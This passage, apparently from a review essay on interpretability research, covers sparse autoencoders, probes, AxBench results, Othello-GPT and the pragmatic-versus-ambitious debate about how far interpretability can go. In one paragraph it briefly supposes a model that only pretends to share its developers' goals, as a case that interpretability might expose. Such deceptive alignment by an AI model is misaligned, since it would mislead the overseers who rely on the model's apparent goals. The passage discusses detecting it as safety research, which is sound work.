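| SAEs | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

SAEs fail on reproducibility because their features depend on the data used to train them. In one cited case, a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat-format text did not generalise to web text. The grades are judgements rather than measurements, and "maybe" covers a wide range, but the standards are useful because they apply to individual claims, so a method with poor grades can still produce a claim that meets all three.

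### Usefulness is a proxy too

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that success at probing is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are. It is even further from a measure of understanding. On AxBench, a classifier that counted words, without using the model's internals, detected concepts almost as well as the best SAE features. Prompting was the best steering method, but it reveals nothing about how the model works. Even the DeepMind team's nearly perfect linear probe shows only that the activations contain information about harmful intent, not what the model does with it.

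A finding can also improve our understanding without having an obvious use. The discovery that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours" explained a puzzling failure of earlier probes, but it would not help anyone build a better Othello player.

Tests of usefulness also have a problem with external validity. Smith and colleagues say they found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much to conclude from any one result. A method that succeeds on one task may not succeed on others, and a failure may mean only that the task was a bad match for the method. AxBench's linear probe would look excellent if judged on detection but useless if judged on control.

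Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which works on proxy tasks related to safety, from ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. Smith and colleagues lean towards the pragmatic side. They doubt current SAEs are close to finding a model's true concepts and aren't sure such concepts exist. An approximate account of a model might still be enough to reveal that it is only pretending to share its developers' goals.

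Supporters of the ambitious view can reasonably reply that researchers can only test a method on tasks they have thought of, and the failures that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of. Researchers can't use a probe to look for a property they haven't identified. Smith and colleagues recognise this as a reason to value methods that work without labels, though the surprises they found with their own SAEs were as much about the data sets as about the model.

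The two sides could agree on some tests. Success at a task is better evidence of understanding when people who see only the model's inputs and outputs can't do it as well. Detecting concepts in AxBench fails this condition because counting words was nearly enough to do it. Predicting how a model will fail on a new kind of input comes closer, as long as the researchers also test a group that has studied the model's past answers but not its activations.
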